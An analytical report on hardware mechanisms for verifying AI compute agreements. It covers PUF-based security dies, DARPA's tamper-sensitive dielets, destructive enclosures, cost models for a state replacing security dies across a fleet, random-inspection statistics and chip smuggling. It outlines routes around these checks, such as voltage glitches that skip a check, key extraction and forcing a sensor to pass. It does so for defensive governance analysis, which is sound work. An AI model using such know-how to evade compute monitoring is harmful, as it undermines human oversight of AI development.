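*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) puts the fingerprint in the interposer. The interposer must be reconfigurable, with switches that can send signals along different routes. Two signals race along routes of equal length, and a small circuit records which arrives first. Manufacturing variation determines the result, so several hundred races give a pattern unique to that interposer. The interposer then condenses the stable results into one number, *R*.

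At the factory, each chiplet combines *R* with its own secret identity, *u*. In simplified form, the interposer stores

*G* = *H*(*u* ‖ *R*),

where *H* is a one-way function. At each later check, the interposer and the chiplet jointly recompute *G* using garbled circuits, so neither reveals its secret to the other. Tashdid and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 30 microseconds.

If someone moves a chiplet to a different interposer, the check fails because *R* is different there. A counterfeit chiplet in the original package fails because it lacks *u*. But if the attacker has extracted *u* and loaded it into the counterfeit, the check succeeds, because all the race routes are in the interposer, so swapping a chiplet leaves *R* unchanged. InterPUF can therefore tie a secret to a package, but it cannot show that the die holding the secret is the original.

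All the evidence comes from simulation and synthesis. In a simulation of five synthetic chips, repeat readings agreed on 98.2 percent of bits. At that rate, only about 1 percent of 256-bit readings would have every bit correct, and a single wrong bit would completely change *R*. The design tries to prevent this by repeating each race and discarding unstable ones. For 99.99 percent of readings to be correct, each remaining bit could be wrong at most about once in 2.5 million readings, which a simulation of five chips cannot establish. Tashdid and colleagues say that they have not yet built a prototype and that reconfigurable interposers are still a research topic.

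### Who holds the sensor

If the sensor is in the security die, an attacker who replaces that die also removes the sensor and its baseline. The counterfeit can then report that nothing has changed. Detecting a counterfeit requires a sensor outside the security die, and the best place for it is the compute die.

The compute die would time signals from the security die with a fixed circuit that software updates cannot alter. If the fingerprint did not match, the compute die could stop working, which would obstruct an overt attacker. It could also report the failed check in an attestation signed with its own key, which would expose a covert attacker. An attacker might still force the check to "pass", as with a pairing check that ends in a single yes-or-no signal. The chip maker would also have to add the timing circuit to its proprietary design.

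A sensor in the security die is useful when an attacker moves the genuine die elsewhere. The die could take a reading before each attestation and sign only if the fingerprint matched, but a well-timed voltage glitch might make it skip that check. A stronger design would compute the device key from the fingerprint, so the key would no longer exist once the die was separated from its original neighbour. Deric and Holcomb mention key generation as a possible use, but they only tested comparing readings.

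Generating a key is more demanding than comparing readings, because every bit has to come out the same each time. The security die would store correction data to repair small differences. Ageing would destroy an honest owner's key if there were too little correction, while the key would survive the move if there were too much. The receiving transistors are part of the security die, so some of the fingerprint would move with it, which narrows the margin between these two failures. A 256-bit key would also need more than 144 cells if each supplied one bit, but the tested FPGA has enough wires for thousands of cells.

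| Where the sensor is | If a counterfeit replaces the security die | If the genuine security die moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Security die, which checks before signing | No detection | The die stops signing, unless the attacker skips the check |
| Security die, which computes its key from the fingerprint | The counterfeit has no valid key, unless the attacker extracted it first | The key is lost |
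| Compute die | The compute die detects the change, unless the attacker forces the result | The compute die detects the loss, but the moved die can still sign |
| Interposer | The check fails only if the counterfeit lacks the original's secret | The interposer detects the loss, but the moved die can still sign |

The strongest arrangement would have sensors in both dies, each timing signals from the other. The compute die's sensor would detect a counterfeit security die, and the real security die would lose its key if an attacker moved the die. The factory would have to generate the device key after joining the dies, which is also the safest time to register the key.

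### Dies that break when someone removes them

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to develop a die that nobody could remove intact. Its SHIELD programme aimed to keep counterfeit chips out of military equipment. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014) called for a "dielet" 100 micrometres square that cost less than a penny and contained an encryption engine and tamper sensors. Manufacturers would place one in each chip's package. A handheld probe would power the dielet by radio and pass it a challenge from a server. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* adds that the dielet should be too fragile to remove intact, and that its sensors should record, even without power, attempts to desolder or image the chip.

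Freifeld and Chaparala's *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies* describes how the US engineering laboratory Draper approached both goals. To make the dielet fragile, the team etched a pattern into its back, underneath the working circuits. This left silicon only 3 micrometres thick in places, so that removal should either break the dielet or strain its circuits enough to make it useless. Small changes to the pattern had large effects, and some versions made the dielet stronger. Freifeld and Chaparala don't report how many dielets broke during removal attempts.

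The sensor is a transistor with electric charge trapped inside it. Heat and X-rays make some of the charge leak away, even without a battery. Each time the sensor spent about 90 seconds above 200 °C, its voltage fell. Melting solder at 217 °C should therefore lower the voltage too. Soldering at the factory would have the same effect, so the manufacturer would have to record the voltage after assembly. An X-ray dose of 700 rad lowered the voltage by a similar amount, and a detailed X-ray scan typically delivers about 20,000 rad.

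In an accelerator, this sensor would be most useful on the compute die, because it would remain in the package after someone swapped the security die, and an inspector could read it years later. It would not detect an attacker who ground the security die away without generating much heat.

SHIELD produced working hardware. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) shows a dielet embedded in an FPGA's package and reports that a check took one to two seconds. The factory loaded the dielet's 256-bit secret key during wafer testing and gave a copy to the server. Rival states could not accept that arrangement for a security die. AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* reports that SHIELD reached technology readiness level 6, meaning a prototype that works in a realistic setting, and that DARPA was looking for partners to adopt it. The one-cent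 price was still a target in early 2019, according to FCW (2019). DARPA now lists the programme as complete, and there appears to be no public record of widespread use.

The dielet's task was also easier than a security die's would be. The dielet had no electrical connection to the chip beside it, so a correct response showed only that the dielet itself was present. It also didn't have to withstand the conditions inside an accelerator. A security die with equally thin areas would have to survive bonding, years of heating and cooling, and the bending of a large package. If 0.1 percent of security dies cracked each year, an owner of 16,000 accelerators would get 16 false alarms a year, or lose the use of 16 accelerators a year if the design were fail-closed.

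Fragility would mainly prevent an attacker from moving the genuine security die. It would not stop an overt attacker who is willing to destroy the die, and might make destroying it easier.

### Enclosures that destroy a key

An enclosure protects the whole package instead of a single joint, so an attacker has to get through it before starting on the resin and solder. Petrie and Aarne describe passive and active versions. The passive version is the PUF in the enclosure wall, which loses its key if someone drills through the mesh. Patching the hole would not restore the key, because the repaired mesh would not have exactly the same properties. The passive version needs no battery and works even while the accelerator is in storage.

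The active version continuously monitors the wall, for example by measuring the resistance of a mesh or how radio waves travel inside the enclosure. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and rapid temperature changes. When any sensor detects an attack, the enclosure erases its keys. The enclosure needs a battery so that an attacker can't disable the sensors by unplugging the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that there is no single part for an attacker to target first. But each additional trigger could also cause false alarms.

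Losing the key doesn't stop an overt attacker unless the compute die needs the key or the enclosure also disables the chip. To disable the chip, Petrie and Aarne propose antifuses, capacitors that send a destructive voltage through it, or a small amount of nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature. The capacitors would not require changes to the compute die, so a manufacturer could add them to existing designs.

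Cooling makes any such enclosure hard to build. If the wall passes between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall surrounds the cooler too, the heat still has to get out. Petrie and Aarne suggest running coolant pipes through the wall, or sealing a loop of liquid inside and transferring its heat at the boundary. For air cooling, they suggest metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool.

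A larger enclosure is easier to fit around existing equipment but is likely to need opening more often for repairs. If each accelerator had a 1 percent chance of needing repair in a year, an enclosure around a rack of 72 would have about a 52 percent chance of needing to be opened that year. Spare accelerators inside the enclosure could postpone repairs, but an attacker who got through the wall would have access to all the accelerators inside.

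Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost an attacker.

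## Costing the attack across a fleet

Defeating one security die gives a state one unmonitored accelerator, but a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. A verifier therefore has to estimate the cost of repeating the attack across a fleet and the chance that inspectors would notice. Most examples here assume a target of 10,000 altered accelerators, meaning ones that still compute after an attacker has removed or replaced the security die. That number is small compared with current production. The research group Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 9,000 a day.

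### One-time costs

The attacker pays some costs only once. It has to develop a way into the package and will ruin some accelerators while practising. If it needs a counterfeit, it also has to design the die and buy a set of masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print each layer of a chip. Other costs grow with the number of accelerators attacked: labour, machine time, any counterfeit dies, and the accelerators that the work destroys.

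Suppose the one-time costs come to $50 million. That is $500,000 per accelerator if the attacker converts 100 of them, $5,000 if it converts 10,000, and $500 if it converts 100,000. A defence that only raises one-time costs might therefore discourage a company or a small covert programme, but it would hardly affect a state that planned to convert its whole stock.

### The cost of each success

The recurring cost depends heavily on the rework yield, the share of packages that survive the work. If each attempt takes work costing *c*, the accelerator is worth *V* and the rework yield is *y*, each success costs

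(*c* + (1 − *y*)*V*) / *y*.

If a share *y* of attempts succeeds, the attacker needs 1/*y* attempts per success and pays *c* for each. Each failed attempt also destroys an accelerator.

The table values each accelerator at $30,000, which is close to what some Chinese buyers have paid. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The costs of the work are illustrative, because nobody has published the cost of replacing a die in an accelerator package.

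| Work per attempt | Cost per success at 95% yield | At 80% yield | At 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $4,700 | $11,250 | $36,000 |
| $10,000 | $12,100 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| $30,000 | $33,200 | $45,000 | $90,000 |

If each attempt takes $3,000 of work and the yield is 50 percent, altering an accelerator costs more than buying a new one. The two costs are equal at a yield of 55 percent. At 80 percent, each successful alteration costs $11,250, of which $7,500 is for ruined accelerators, so the attacker would save more by improving the yield than by finding cheaper labour. Raising the yield to 90 percent would reduce the cost to about $6,700, while halving the cost of the work would reduce it only to about $9,400.

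The formula assumes a constant yield, but yield is often lower in early attempts, as the CMS detector team found. If an attacker had a 30 percent yield in the first 1,000 attempts and 90 percent after that, they would destroy about 1,780 accelerators to reach 10,000 successes, 700 of them in the first 1,000 attempts.

Scarcity makes each failure more expensive. If an accelerator were worth $100,000, each successful attack would cost $28,750 at an 80 percent yield. Salvaging parts from the failures would recover some of the loss. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that already recover valuable silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned Nvidia products.

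A state that has openly left the agreement and can't buy more accelerators may care less about money than about how many of its accelerators survive. If it owned 100,000 and had a 50 percent yield, converting them all would destroy half its computing power. In a fail-open design, it could avoid most of that loss by cutting power to the security dies.

### The cost of keys

These figures leave out registered keys. A covert attacker needs one for every counterfeit, and an overt attacker needs them only if the compute die checks for them. If each die has its own key, extraction is a further step that can fail. Let *k* be the cost of trying to extract a key and *q* the share of tries that succeed. If a failure at either step makes the accelerator useless to the attacker, each success costs

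(*c* + *k* + (1 − *qy*)*V*) / (*qy*).

With *k* = $10,000 and both success rates at 80 percent, only 64 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs about $37,200 instead of $11,250. If all the dies shared one key, the attacker would have to extract it only once.

The next table gives totals for 10,000 altered accelerators. The totals include the $50 million of one-time costs, plus an assumed $20 million for developing an extraction method where the attacker needs one.

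| Keys the attacker needs | Attempts | Accelerators lost | Total cost | Cost per altered accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,500 | 2,500 | $163 million | $16,250 |
| One key shared by all dies | 12,500 | 2,500 | $183 million | $18,250 |
| A different key for each die | 15,625 | 5,625 | $442 million | $44,200 |

Under these assumptions, giving each die its own key adds about $260 million to the attacker's costs and more than doubles the losses. A software flaw like the one behind BadFuse could make extraction cheap and reliable, bringing *k* close to zero and *q* close to 100 percent. The attacker's total cost would then be about the same as with a shared key.

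### Repair and conversion capacity

China has a large industry that reworks Nvidia hardware. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report from July 2025, describes about a dozen small companies that repair accelerators the United States has banned from sale in China. One firm in Shenzhen had repaired gaming graphics cards for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. By mid-2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 each, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another Shenzhen firm could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10 percent of the original price. For a $30,000 accelerator that would be $3,000, which is the lowest cost of work in the first table. However, these repairs are much easier than replacing a die.

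Other factories convert gaming cards for use in AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* relays a Financial Times report that one factory processed around 1,000 cards in November 2023 and more than 4,000 in December. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a later, automated line where robotic arms remove the graphics chips, other machines place and solder them on new boards, and a visual inspection system checks the alignment.

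The latest figures are higher but less certain. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarises an October 2026 estimate that workshops convert thousands of cards a day, and notes that the estimate rests on leaked footage. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) also reports mass conversion, but its headline refers to a secret recording, so it may not be independent evidence.

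Almost all of this work is done on circuit boards, which is the easiest level of rework because the dies inside each package stay where they are. Reuters lists memory faults among the repairs but doesn't report that anyone replaced a memory stack inside an accelerator package. The conversion figures therefore can't be used to estimate *y* for a die on an interposer.

Trained technicians, automated soldering lines and test rooms are available in large numbers. If a state laboratory developed a reliable method, it would have people and companies to help it expand. At 80 percent yield, 10,000 successes take 12,500 attempts. A firm that handled 500 attempts a month would need 25 months, and a dozen such firms would need about two months.

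Work inside a package would probably be slower. If each package took 11 hours, as it did with Hunt and colleagues' gentle plasma, and each machine treated one package at a time, 12,500 packages would take 137,500 machine-hours, or about 31 machines running continuously for six months. A state could afford that many machines, so slow processing alone would not prevent the attack.

The same evidence is a strong argument against putting a security chip on the circuit board instead of in the package, because existing repair firms could probably remove board-mounted chips in large numbers.

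### Accounting for ruined accelerators

A covert attacker has to explain the accelerators it destroys, because their attestations stop. To succeed on 10,000 accelerators, it would destroy about another 530 at a yield of 95 percent, 2,500 at 80 percent, and 10,000 at 50 percent.

How suspicious the losses look depends on how many accelerators fail anyway. Suppose an owner of 100,000 normally scraps 2 percent a year, or 2,000. Losing another 2,500 in a single year would more than double that total. Spread over five years, the extra losses would add 500 a year, a 25 percent increase that the owner might blame on a bad batch or poor cooling. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, a range wide enough that many deliberate losses could pass for ordinary failures.

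The owner could also report a successfully altered accelerator as destroyed and run it in secret. The accelerator would then need no registered key, because the verifier would no longer expect attestations from it. To prevent this, the agreement could require the owner to hand over every dead accelerator. Inspectors would check that each package matched a registered identity, then look for signs that someone had opened it.

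Inspectors can learn much more from a package that no longer works because they are free to destroy it. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes how a commercial laboratory examined a stack of 12 memory dies from a current Nvidia accelerator. The laboratory used X-rays, cross-sections and an electron microscope, and removed the stack's layers one at a time.

### Random inspection

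Inspectors also need to check accelerators that still work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that they choose a random sample by identifier, often at short notice, and that cameras record activity in data centres, in storage and during transport. If the owner has altered a share *f* of its accelerators, and an inspection recognises an altered one with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of *n* is

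1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

If a state had altered 10,000 out of 100,000 accelerators and inspectors recognised half of the altered ones they examined, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If the same 10,000 were in a fleet of a million, the chance would fall to about 26 percent. The table shows how many accelerators inspectors would have to examine to raise that chance to 95 percent.

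| Share altered | If inspection recognises 90% | If it recognises 50% | If it recognises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 332 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 3,328 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

These numbers are manageable unless the altered share is very small or the inspection method is poor. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying AI training through chip inspections, estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, one person could check 598 accelerators in about seven months. Detailed scans might take longer per chip, but at an assumed four hours each, one machine running continuously would finish 598 in about 100 days.

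The paper also suggests taking chips to a neutral site, which would suit an owner who doesn't want inspectors in its data centres. It warns that several owners might each contribute a few chips to one secret project. Inspectors should therefore treat all the accelerators in a state as a single fleet.

Detection becomes more likely over time, because rework usually leaves permanent marks. Inspecting a sample of 60 accelerators every three months would give about a 91 percent chance of catching at least one altered accelerator within two years, even if only 1 percent were altered and inspectors recognised half of those. The 26 percent chance of detection from a single sample might be enough to deter a covert attacker that would lose at least four times as much by being caught as it expected to gain. Petrie and Aarne likewise require tamper evidence to reveal tampering with large numbers of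 devices. They note that older kinds of seal may not be perfectly secure, but think it would be hard to defeat them on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

The formula can overestimate the chance of catching an attacker, because it treats each inspection as an independent chance to recognise rework. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the inspectors' method cannot detect this attacker's kind of rework at all. With 10 percent of accelerators altered, a sample of 60 would then catch the attacker only about half the time, and a larger sample would hardly help. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using several unrelated methods and by practising on packages that a cooperating laboratory had secretly reworked.

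False alarms limit how strict the inspection can be. If inspectors wrongly flagged 1 percent of untouched accelerators, a sample of 598 would produce about six false alarms. They might have to take those packages apart to check for tampering, destroying about $180,000 worth of hardware.

### Traces that rework leaves

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether inspectors can identify accelerator packages with a replaced die, so *d* is a guess. The table lists changes that rework could cause.

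| Trace | Best method | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Solder joints with unusual shapes, heights or voids | High-resolution X-ray | A well-controlled soldering process |
| Solder forced out of joints under neighbouring memory stacks | High-resolution X-ray | Removal with little heat |
| A die that is tilted or out of line | X-ray | An accurate bonding machine |
| Gaps or poor adhesion in the resin under the die | Acoustic microscope | Careful refilling, or gaps too thin to detect |
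| Scratches, new glue or a poorly fitting lid | Visual inspection | A new lid |

X-rays show solder clearly because it is much denser than the silicon and resin around it, but they show resin poorly. An acoustic microscope is better at finding gaps in resin because sound reflects strongly from air. Onishi and colleagues found that it isn't reliable for very thin gaps. The package's lid can also interfere with the signal. Removing the lid would leave marks that a later inspector might mistake for tampering, so inspectors would have to record them.

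An X-ray scan has to show details of a few micrometres to reveal the shape of a micro-bump. Scanning a whole package at that resolution would be slow, but inspectors know where the security die should be and could scan only that area and the nearest memory joints.

Scanning each package at the factory would probably improve detection. Small voids form in solder in an irregular pattern that an attacker would find hard to reproduce under a new die. Inspectors could compare later scans with the original instead of judging whether the joints looked normal. If the package contained a sensor like Draper's, which loses charge under X-rays, inspectors would have to read the sensor before scanning.

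Grinding the security die away would leave an obvious gap. Filling the gap with blank silicon might fool someone looking from above, but an X-ray would show that the die's metal wiring was missing.

### Undeclared chips

A state could avoid all this work by obtaining accelerators it never declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a covert cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected. Making the security die harder to replace therefore does little to stop covert cheating if undeclared accelerators are easier to hide. The paper adds that a cheater could combine small violations of several kinds.

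Smuggling has already supplied far more than 10,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power.

Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes how Bloomberg traced a rack of restricted GB300 chips to the manufacturer Gigabyte Technology. These cases concern export controls, which don't include inspections of the buyer's data centres. Smuggling might be harder under an agreement that tracked every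 chip from the factory.

*China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that banned Blackwell systems cost up to $1.1 million on the black market in June 2026, about twice their original price. By November, a B300 rack cost $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The next table compares an undeclared accelerator at twice the $30,000 price with an altered one. It includes the accelerator's purchase price and uses the earlier assumptions for 10,000 accelerators.

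| Route | Cost per unmonitored accelerator |
|---|---|
| Alter a declared accelerator, no key needed | $46,250 |
| Alter a declared accelerator, one shared key | $48,250 |
| Buy an undeclared accelerator at twice the normal price | $60,000 |
| Alter a declared accelerator, a different key for each die | $74,200 |

In this example, tampering costs more than buying accelerators on the black market if each chip has its own key, but less if the chips share one. A state that already owned the declared accelerators might ignore the $30,000 purchase price, which would make tampering look cheaper. But any accelerator it moved to secret work would no longer be available for declared, legitimate use.

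The state would also have to hide the undeclared accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites and other methods can still find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts). They can't rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 by actively concealing it. The 10,000 threshold rests on a single study of public satellite images, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better.

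Splitting up the accelerators would make them harder to find. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses about 1 megawatt and can have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ten small sites could then do almost the same work as one large one.

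A count of existing accelerators would not necessarily reveal 10,000 missing ones either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

The undeclared route should become harder as those older chips lose their value. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could track new ones, because only a few companies make advanced chips and their memory. If manufacturers also put a security die in every new accelerator, a smuggler would have to steal compute dies before assembly or deal with the security die afterwards. Nobody would expect a smuggled accelerator to attest, so individual keys would not add to the buyer's costs, and the security die would hinder the buyer only in a fail-closed design.
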